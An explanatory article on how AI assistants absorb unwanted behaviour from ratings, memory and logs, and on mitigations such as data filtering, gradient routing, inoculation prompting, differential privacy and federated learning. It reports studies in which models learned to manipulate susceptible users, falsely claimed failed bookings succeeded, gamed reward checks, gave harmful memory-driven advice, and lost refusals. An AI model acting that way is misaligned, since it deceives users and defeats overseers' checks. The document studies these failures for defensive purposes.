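Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me". A rating given right after the reply can't reflect that regret. But the study is observational, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. The researchers usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation, so most of their figures describe potential harm.

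They also found conversations in which Claude called other people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advised the user on what to do about the relationship. Those people can't rate the reply, so user ratings can't be relied on to show when it harms them. If Marta complains about Paul and enjoys hearing that he is selfish, her thumbs-up rewards a judgment based on one side of the story. A thumbs-up for a reply that reveals Paul's illness to explain why he cancelled dinner would likewise reward the disclosure.

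People do not always prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgments between pairs of replies. People chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

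Results also depended on who was judging and how. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the reply they prefer, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. A company can therefore reduce the pressure toward flattery by choosing its raters carefully and checking their preferences on claims that need correcting, but it has less control over who clicks the thumbs-up button in its product.

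### Learning to single out susceptible users

Even if nearly all users reward honesty, training can teach a model to treat the others differently. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for advice. 980 give a thumbs-up only to honest advice, and 20 only when the chatbot encourages a bad idea. Honest advice for everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, and encouragement for everyone gets 20. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can get all 1,000 by encouraging only the 20 and being honest with the rest. The company would see approval rise from 98% to 100%, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

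In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model with 8 billion weights on conversations with simulated users that had been rated positive or negative. In therapy-style chats, some users rewarded the model for supporting urges such as drug use. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

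The users' descriptions hinted, for example, that a person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers stopped stating this directly. In a real product, stored memory could supply similar hints.

In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model still had an incentive to avoid reporting errors, so it learned a less obvious tactic and discouraged users from booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

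Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, including when only 2% of therapy users were susceptible. The safety examples improved the test scores without removing the behaviour in therapy chats, so someone relying on the scores could have been falsely reassured.

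These experiments show that ratings alone can teach targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often deployed products learn it. Language models played the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. They call one of their four settings unrealistic. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a follow-up with the same limitation, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained four newer open models on conversations that simulated users preferred. Models trained on biased users' preferences were more dishonest than those trained on normal users' preferences. The gap was larger when the models learned to imitate the preferred conversations than when they were trained with the rating-based method Williams and colleagues used.

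### Habits that come from memory

A system can acquire such habits without any change to its weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI also found that memory worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

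Agents that store lessons from their own work can change more. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent spend three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that worked. They then asked it for harmful code, with those strategies in its context window. The underlying model had not changed, but the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% before the three rounds to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

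The researchers suspect that agents rely on past experience without considering whether it fits the new situation. The study compared an agent with stored strategies to one with none, so it doesn't show whether the advice itself mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had a similar effect. The practical lesson, as stated in the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), is that evidence that an agent has become more capable isn't evidence that it is safe.

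Later work adds to the evidence that memory can make agents less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents doing simulated household tasks stored experiences only from harmless tasks. Their safety still fell sharply at first, and none returned to its starting level. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents gave far fewer unsafe answers after researchers removed their accumulated memory.

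Shao and colleagues also studied agents that remember which actions earned good ratings. A customer-service agent whose past refunds had pleased customers began offering refunds that nobody had requested. A medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good ratings, so when a user reported having been shot, it offered comforting words and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote 40 such cases, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of the cases, but never did so without memory.

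The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60 and then deteriorated sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. When the researchers instead had models train their own weights for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. If a product shares lessons between users, as Muse does in some form, a lesson from one misleading success could affect many people.

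In February 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from four of them without memory, with memory, and with memory plus a safety reminder in the prompt.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 → 0 | 0 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 50 → 30 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 → 0 | 0 → 100 → 70 | 0 → 100 → 80 | 0 → 20 → 0 |
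| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 80 → 70 | 0 → 50 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 |

Ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of the customer-service cases once they had the misleading memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any area, so the problem isn't inevitable. The sales results are weaker evidence about the effect of memory, because the same ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of the sales cases without the memories.

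Reminders worked inconsistently. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, which lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the newer test, a reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe sales answers but had no effect on its unsafe customer-service answers, and it made Seed-OSS-36B's sales answers less safe. A builder shouldn't rely on such an instruction without testing it in each area where the agent works.

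The percentages describe how models respond to histories that researchers designed to mislead them. Each area had ten cases, so one different answer changes a result by 10 percentage points. In the newer test, another model judged which answers were unsafe. Real records would also include refunds that caused trouble and reassurance that failed, and an agent might learn from these to be more careful. Shao and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they simulated whole interactions, but no real customers or patients were involved.

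Experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their standing instructions. They then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden malicious commands. Attacks succeeded less often against all four models, and the rate for the weakest fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Many popular posts on the site discussed security, so the agents may simply have learned from unusually cautious posts.

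Agents can also go wrong by reusing tools they have stored. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and other listed details from customer records. It later reused the program on medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The program had worked on its original task, so the agent had no reason from experience to think it was unsuitable for the new one.

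### Signals to watch

A builder who trains on reactions or lets an agent store its successes should watch for the following:

- Falling activity rates. Track how often the system edits, books or answers, along with how often it succeeds. If edits fall from 60 to 40 per 100 requests while the share that users keep rises from 80% to 90%, users keep 36 edits where they used to keep 48.
- Outcomes dropped from the data. Count discarded examples by cause, such as broken tool calls, timeouts and abandoned sessions, and check whether they are concentrated on difficult tasks. A person should read a sample.
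- Behaviour that differs by type of user. Send the same request with different invented profiles and compare the replies, using situations close to those in the training data. If harmful replies rise from 5% to 60% among the most dependent 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only 1.1 percentage points.
- Good ratings followed by bad results. Check whether the booking exists, whether the refund was justified, and whether the user still approves a week later.
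- Sudden changes after a success. Repeat a fixed set of requests with memory on and off, especially after the agent stores a highly rated but unusual action.
- Costs to people who can't rate the reply. Review highly rated replies that reveal something about a bystander or pass judgment on one.

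## Limiting what training can absorb

Those signals appear only after training has changed the model, but a developer can prevent many unwanted changes earlier. The options arise in roughly this order: not collecting the data, removing or replacing parts of it, excluding some words from the loss, restricting which weights can change, limiting each record's influence, and correcting the finished model. No single option works for facts, capabilities and propensities alike.

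### Leaving data out and replacing details

If the company never collects Paul's remark, no filter has to recognize it later. The company could train a scheduling assistant on Marta's requests and the dates she accepts, and leave out what her guests say, but the model would then get less practice with conversations among several people.

If the company does train on household conversations, it can replace private details with invented ones. "Paul has dialysis on Tuesdays" might become "Omar has pottery on Tuesdays", with the same change in the reply. The model can still learn that a weekly commitment rules out an evening. Each conversation needs different replacements, because if Paul always becomes Omar, the training data still links everything said about him.

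The canary experiments showed the danger of removing a detail from the prompt but not from the reply, and even a good filter will sometimes do this. Suppose a filter catches 98% of personal details, and 1,000 examples mention an illness in both the prompt and the reply. If its errors are independent, it will on average miss both mentions in fewer than one example, but in about 20 it will remove the illness from the prompt and leave it in the reply. Once the filter finds a detail, it should therefore search the whole example again for it.

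A filter can also target a whole subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine. For some models, they removed every document that a classifier labelled as medical. For others, they kept the documents but replaced the medical words with a neutral marker. When they replaced medical words, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the largest model then matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Documents on other subjects often contain a few medical sentences, and models can learn from these. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from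 phrases scattered through English pages.

This result is less useful to a company that adapts an existing model. The base model behind Marta's assistant already contains knowledge about dialysis, so filtering household conversations can only prevent it from gaining more. Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology texts, but only 44% of the texts it flagged were hazardous.

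### Leaving words out of the loss

Rathi and Radford also tried loss masking, in which the model reads the medical words but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. To measure how much each model had failed to learn, they fine-tuned it on medical text until it caught up with an ordinary model. They compared the amount of text this took with the amount needed by a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning, a procedure meant to remove knowledge after training. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model, those trained with loss masking 3 times as much, and those trained with word removal 13 times as much. Masking worked better than dropping documents, but the model still learned something from the medical words it read, presumably because they helped it predict the words around them.

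Masking "dialysis" in an assistant's reply stops training from directly pushing the model to produce the word, but the phrase "because of Paul's" and a later sentence about his kidneys still count toward the loss. Masking suits details that the reply needs in order to make sense, and the mask should cover the whole passage about those details.

Neither method prevents a developer from teaching a model to decline questions on the subject. After refusal training, the model trained with medical words removed declined medical questions twice as often as the ordinary model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The masked model declined slightly fewer medical questions than the ordinary model.

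### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering relies on a model learning only from what a text is about. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found an exception they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes chose cats.

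In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that skills and harmful habits can also pass this way. They taught a model to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed any text about counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers used adapters only in the model's attention layers. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

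In another experiment, researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at chess and had it generate lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible number, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. A teacher's love of cats slightly shifts which numbers it writes, and the shift depends on how that model connects cats and numbers internally. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a student can pick up the bias from this shift only if it has the same connections, which unrelated models are unlikely to develop independently. When Dubiński and colleagues used a student from a different model family, its letter counting didn't improve.

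A different base model isn't a complete safeguard, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of tests with small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, and their median rise was 0.8 points.

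Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the adapter's size, usually faded when the standing instructions differed between training and testing, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo, however, observed it when they also trained all the weights. Rewording the data is also an uncertain remedy. Earlier experiments found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, but in one family of small models, keeping only how often each number appeared preserved 40% to 92% of the effect.

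A product that trains on its own logs meets the main condition, because an earlier version of the same model wrote the replies. If that version had learned to flatter users, deleting every flattering reply might not keep the habit out of the next version. None of these studies showed this happening in a deployed product, where the data is larger and more varied. As a precaution, a company can inspect the replies and also test the model that wrote them for unwanted habits. Another option is to have a model from a different family write the replies.

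### Confining unwanted learning to removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes letting a model learn unwanted material in weights that the developer can later delete. The training program computes the gradient as usual, then sets parts of it to zero according to the example's label, so that unwanted examples change only those weights.

Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved a small share of the weights for biology, and articles labelled as biology changed only those weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off during training so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on the rest normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of general performance, the model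 did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. The method required about 5% to 6% more computing.

Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once some weights specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changes mostly those weights. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million weights.

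Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking. Their method, GRAFT, adds a permanent and a temporary adapter to an existing model:

1. The model attempts a task with both adapters on and receives its usual reward.
2. A monitor, which may miss some kinds of cheating, checks the attempt.
3. If the monitor flags it, training changes only the temporary adapter. Otherwise training changes both.
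4. In parallel, the model practises a similar task that offers no way to cheat, with only the permanent adapter on.
5. After training, the developer deletes the temporary adapter.

The monitor's verdict affects which weights change but not the reward, so training doesn't favour cheating that the monitor misses over cheating that it catches.

In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights solved number puzzles and returned each solution together with the program that checks it. It could cheat by making the check always pass, which the monitor caught, or by deleting the rule that each number may be used only once, which the monitor missed. When the researchers penalized the cheating the monitor caught, the model stopped doing it but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, both kinds of cheating fell to nearly zero once the temporary adapter was removed, and the model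 solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

Penalties could fail the same way in a coding product. If Cursor had penalized Composer's broken tool calls without noticing its needless questions, training might have produced more questions. But Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties are good enough. Deleting the temporary adapter can also remove useful skills. And if the model cheats on every attempt, training has no honest attempts to reinforce.

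The researchers also trained a model with 32 billion weights on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating sessions were labeled. When a prompt told the GRAFT model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered sessions cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, so GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each figure comes from a single training run.

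Giving each household its own adapter also confines learning to that household, but it doesn't separate wanted from unwanted learning. It can keep Paul's details out of other households' assistants without stopping Marta's assistant from memorizing them.

### Supplying the habit during training

Some useful training examples also show an unwanted habit, such as good advice that flatters the user. A developer can keep these examples and induce the model to flatter users during training. Because the model is already flattering users, the flattery in the examples does little to change its weights. After training, the developer removes whatever induced the flattery.

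Inoculation prompting limits what a model absorbs by adding an instruction to the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model toward playful, brief replies. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the finished model was almost as playful as one trained without that request, but it had picked up almost none of the brevity.

Inoculation makes a model less likely to show a habit but may leave it able to do so when prompted. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour well beyond programming. When the training prompts described the assistant as malicious and evil, the models rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts afterwards, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back.

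In preventative steering, the developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations during fine-tuning to strengthen a trait, then leaves it out when the model goes into use. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models fine-tuned to be sycophantic or to make things up. Without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait. With the strongest steering, they still scored 28% to 95%.

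Steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests. Steering with the vector for making things up lowered the success rate of attacks on one safety test by 39 to 85 percentage points, perhaps because it counteracted damage that fine-tuning had done to the models' refusals. With the sycophancy vector, the largest model complied with 59% of unsafe requests on one test, up from 42%, while results on another test improved slightly. Scores for general knowledge hardly changed. These results also come from single runs.

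### Limiting each record's influence

Filters, masks and routing all require someone to identify the unwanted material. Differential privacy doesn't, because it limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains. The standard method changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of *B* examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each example.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖*g*ᵢ‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is greater than a limit *C*, scale it down to *C*.
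4. Average the clipped gradients, add random noise, and use the result to update the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

The noisy average is

(1/*B*) · [Σ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + *C*σ*z*]

where *z* is a random draw for each weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the amount of noise. Suppose *B* is 1,000, *C* is 1 and σ is 1. If the conversation about Paul's dialysis produces a gradient of length 20, clipping reduces it to 1, and it can move the average by at most 0.001. The noise on each weight is typically about as large, which helps hide it. A pattern that appears in 500 of the examples could move the average by up to 0.5 and would stand out clearly. The model can therefore still learn common habits and skills, including how to infer illnesses from calendars.

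For the formal definition, take two datasets that differ only in one person's data. Let *P*(*E*) and *Q*(*E*) be the probabilities that training on each of them gives a result in some set *E*. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *E*,

*P*(*E*) ≤ e^ε · *Q*(*E*) + δ

and the same holds with *P* and *Q* swapped. The term δ is a small allowance for cases outside the main bound. If δ is zero, seeing the trained model can change the odds that the data included a particular person's record by a factor of at most e^ε.

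### When a bystander appears in several users' data

The guarantee depends on what the company counts as one person's data. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice hopes Bob's recovery from surgery is going well. If the company counts the email only as Alice's, the guarantee for each user doesn't fully cover Bob, because other people's emails may mention his surgery too.

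Suppose the company promises ε = 2 for each user, and five users have mentioned Paul. Removing every trace of him means changing the data of all five. Each change can multiply the probability of a given result by up to e², or about 7. Together, the five changes can multiply it by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee for Paul is only ε = 10.

Suppose Paul's employer thinks there is a 1% chance that his illness is in the training data. With ε = 2, studying the model could raise that estimate to at most about 7%. With ε = 10, the limit is 99.6%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of 1 + e² + e⁴ + e⁶ + e⁸, or about 3,400. If it was 0.00001 for each user, it is about 0.03 for Paul. The model may reveal far less about him than these worst-case limits allow, but the company can't promise him the protection it promises its users.

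Ganesh and colleagues solve this for email by counting each message as belonging to its sender and all its recipients. The company then keeps a subset in which nobody appears in more than *k* messages. In their small example, with five emails among four people, a cap of two leaves at most three emails. Finding the largest subset is computationally hard in general, but a simple greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones in most tests. The company sets the noise to cover a change in any *k* examples at once, as *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) explains.

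This works because an email lists its senders and recipients. There is no such list when Paul speaks from Marta's sofa, or when she talks about him the next day. To count his appearances, the company would have to recognize him across five households, which would create a record he probably wouldn't want it to have. It could instead promise ε = 0.4 for each user. Anyone who appears in up to five users' data would then have a guarantee of ε = 2, but the extra noise would make the model worse.

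### Correcting the finished model

If a model has already absorbed something unwanted, a developer can train it further to suppress it, but the suppression is often easy to reverse. Shilov and colleagues applied a leading unlearning method to a model that knew biology, then fine-tuned it on biology again. The model regained its original level of biology knowledge in 50 steps, while models trained with routing or strict filtering took 350 steps to reach that level.

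In the study of hospital letters, Szep and colleagues compared corrections after training with two methods that act during it:

- Differential privacy, with ε = 6 for each letter. The data didn't show which letters belonged to the same patient, so patients with several letters had weaker protection.
- Regularization, which alternated normal training with steps that suppressed marked names.
- Unlearning, which lowered the probability of marked names after training.
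- Preference training, which showed the finished model the same passages with personal details visible and masked, and trained it to prefer the masked version.

The table gives their results for the smallest Llama model. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans matched the doctors' plans, with a maximum of 1. Both leakage columns come from the test that supplied a name's first letter, with the number of distinct names in brackets.

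| Method | Task score | Right name for the letter | Any name in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.523 | 25 (15) | 9,638 (3,974) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 91 (15) | 11,754 (4,453) |
| Differential privacy | 0.699 | 30 (11) | 5,624 (1,589) |
| Regularization | 0.677 | 6,841 (142) | 17,102 (6,601) |
| Unlearning | 0.673 | 31 (13) | 9,456 (3,593) |
| Preference training | 0.708 | 31 (13) | 6,298 (2,860) |
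| Differential privacy, then preference training | 0.682 | 34 (13) | 6,108 (1,798) |

Differential privacy reduced the number of distinct names in the last column by 64%, more than any other method. But the model had produced 3,974 of these names before it was trained on the letters, so most of the reduction must reflect fewer guesses rather than less memorization. The middle column includes the outlier of 91. Over repeated runs, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 46 correct names, while differential privacy, unlearning and preference training averaged 27 to 31, close to the untuned model's 25. These three methods may have removed most of what fine-tuning added, but it had added only about 21 correct names on average.

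Regularization made the leaks far worse, and the researchers attribute this to its conflicting training goals. The combination of differential privacy and preference training scored lower on the task than either method alone and leaked slightly more than differential privacy alone in both comparisons.

Szep and colleagues describe training with differential privacy as unstable because it often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and longer training, and its results varied between runs. Yet in their comparison of repeated runs, its task score varied less than any other method's. The averages suggest they ran it three times and the other methods five times, so this comparison is uneven.

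Unlearning and preference training gave steadier trade-offs between privacy and accuracy than differential privacy did, and results on the other datasets support this. On the synthetic financial documents, differential privacy lowered accuracy from 87% to 75% but reduced leaked names by only 1%. Preference training kept accuracy at 79% and reduced leaks by 27%, while unlearning kept it at 76% and reduced leaks by 25%. On the small set of pathology reports, differential privacy cut the task score from 0.86 to 0.55, probably because a small dataset gives the model less signal relative to the added noise.

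Preference training had its largest effect on the model with 8 billion weights. It reduced the count of names that appeared anywhere in the dataset from 7,564 to 43, while differential privacy left it at 6,594. The task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. The count of names matched to the correct letter fell to 3, far below the 83 the model had guessed before fine-tuning. The model had evidently learned to avoid writing names, but it may not have forgotten them. A builder can check by measuring the exposure of planted secrets and by briefly fine-tuning a copy to see whether the names come back. To be sure a detail is gone, the company has to return to a checkpoint from before the model learned it, or retrain without it.

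### Matching the method to the problem

No study compared all of these methods on the same problem, so the choices below are judgments based on separate experiments.

| Unwanted learning | Best first choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander's private details | Don't collect them, or replace them in both prompt and reply | Filters miss paraphrases and indirect clues |
| Rare details that no filter recognizes | Differential privacy, with a cap on each person's appearances | Lowers quality, especially with little data, and is hard to apply to people who are only mentioned |
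| Knowledge of a whole subject | Remove the relevant words, or use gradient routing if labels are unreliable | Doesn't remove what the base model already knows |
| Reward hacking that a monitor only partly detects | Gradient routing into a temporary adapter | May remove useful skills too |
| A habit that runs through otherwise useful examples | Inoculation prompting | Certain prompts can bring the habit back |
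| A trait of the model that wrote the training data | Use a model from another family to write the data | Weak transfer is still possible |
| Something already in the weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain, with preference training as a stopgap | Preference training may only hide it |

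## Choosing between learning on the device, across devices and on a server

Most ways of limiting or correcting what a model learns require someone to see the training data or test the result. Whether the company can do either depends on where the learning takes place.

Marta's assistant could learn in three places. It could learn on her speaker, by keeping a memory file or training a personal adapter there, and send neither to the company. It could take part in federated learning, in which many devices compute updates on their own data and a server combines those updates into one shared model. Or it could upload her conversations to a server for central training.

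| | On the device | Across devices | On a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | Anyone who can get into the device | The same people, though the server may infer some of it from the updates | The company, its contractors and anyone who breaks in |
| Who can inspect what the system learned | The owner, if it is text; hardly anyone, if it is an adapter | The company can test the shared model but can't look up the data behind a result | The company can test the model and search the data |
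| Who can undo it | The owner, by deleting the memory or adapter | The company, for everyone at once; it can't simply subtract one home's contribution | The company, which can delete a record and retrain without it |

A personal system isn't necessarily local. Each Muse user has a separate assistant, but it runs in Meta's cloud. A speaker that backs up its adapter to the company's servers also no longer keeps what it learns only on the device.

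### A federated round, step by step

Suppose the company wants to improve its scheduling model with data from many homes:

1. The server picks 1,000 idle speakers and sends them the current weights.
2. Each speaker trains the model for a few steps on its own stored conversations.
3. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is its update.
4. It disguises the update and sends it to the server.
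5. The server adds up the updates, applies their average to the shared model and starts the next round.

If speaker *k* has *n*ₖ examples, all the speakers together have *n*, and Δₖ is the speaker's update, the new weights are

θnew = θold + Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · Δₖ

The disguise in step 4 is secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. Suppose the updates to one weight are 3 from Marta's speaker, 5 from Lena's and −2 from Ivan's. Each pair of speakers shares a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for Marta and Lena, 17 for Marta and Ivan, and 9 for Lena and Ivan, Marta's speaker sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, Lena's sends 5 − 40 + 9 = −26, and Ivan's sends −2 − 17 − 9 = −28. The total is 6, the same as 3 + 5 − 2. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a huge range, so a disguised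 value reveals nothing by itself.

If Ivan's speaker loses its connection before sending, its secret numbers no longer cancel, and the other devices have to help the server remove them. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google's earlier protocols therefore needed phones to stay online through several exchanges, which limited their use. The new protocol needs one message from each device. The server adds up the encrypted values, and small committees of devices hold the hints that unlock only the total, with noise added.

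Secure aggregation hides which home sent each update, but it doesn't remove anything from the total. If only one home's conversations mention dialysis, the combined update can still contain a trace of those conversations.

### What an update can reveal

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that updates reveal information unrelated to the task. The attacker is an ordinary participant who, like everyone in the training, receives the shared model after each round. It can subtract its own contribution from the change in the model to isolate what came from the others. The attacker also computes updates from its own photos, some with sunglasses and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart.

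When two participants trained a model to recognize gender, this classifier detected batches of photos with sunglasses perfectly (an AUC of 1.0), although sunglasses were almost uncorrelated with gender in the data. The researchers could also tell when a particular person began to appear in the other participant's photos. For three of five people, the AUC was above 0.8 even when half the photos in the batch showed somebody else. These people are like bystanders, because the photos belong to another person.

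Text leaked more directly, because the models stored a list of numbers for each word and a batch changed only the lists for the words it contained. The update therefore showed which words the participant had used. An attacker who saw updates to a model that predicted review scores could infer almost perfectly what kind of doctor a review was about, using words such as "kidney" to identify urologists.

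These attacks weaken as more participants join. In the photo experiments, the AUC was about 0.8 with 12 participants and fell as more joined, though some review writers could still be identified among 30 participants. When participants trained on all their data before sending anything, as in step 2 above, the attack detected two faces among three to five participants but failed to detect two others. The attacker also needs labelled examples of what it is looking for.

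Simple defences did little. Sharing only 10% of each update lowered the AUC for a writer's home region from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, made the attack stronger. Differential privacy for each participant should work in theory, but when the researchers tried it with 30 or fewer participants, the model failed to learn because there were too few updates to outweigh the noise. A handful of clinics training a model together would face the same problem.

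A more ambitious attack, gradient inversion, tries to rebuild the training data. The server starts with a guessed picture *x*, computes the update that this picture would have caused, and adjusts the guess until that update resembles the real one from the hidden picture *x*\*:

choose *x* to minimize *d*(∇L(*x*), ∇L(*x*\*))

where *d* measures how far apart the two gradients are. Early papers produced recognizable photographs this way, often from simplified models. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested more realistic ones and gave the attacker the correct labels. Three object detectors resisted under normal training, and one of them became vulnerable only when devices trained it in a mode meant for making predictions. The researchers conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern, performance-optimized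 image models, even if the update comes from a single picture. They assume a server that follows the rules and has no generative model of what the pictures probably look like. A server that tampers with the model, or has such prior knowledge, may do better.

Research on text suggests a greater risk than the research on images. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructs text from language-model gradients better than earlier attacks did, with the largest gains on long passages and larger batches, where those attacks had been weak. *TIGER* (2026) warns that older attacks worked poorly on rounded or noisy updates, so their failures may understate the risk. These are laboratory results, and they don't show that anyone can recover typed messages from a working product. A system that sums thousands of updates and adds noise is much harder to attack than one that exposes a single device's gradient. Still, a builder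 who works with text shouldn't rely on the reassuring results for images.

Uncertainty about these attacks has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patients' information, and the project ended without an extension. The model used tables of patient data, so the results for images couldn't have settled whether its weights could expose that information.

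### Google's keyboard

Google introduced federated learning in 2017, and its best-documented use is Gboard, the company's phone keyboard. In February 2022 Google released a next-word model for Spanish, its first production model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). The guarantee covers everything one user contributes, which is stronger than covering a single message.

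Google states its budgets in ρ, a different unit from ε, though smaller is again stronger. A standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

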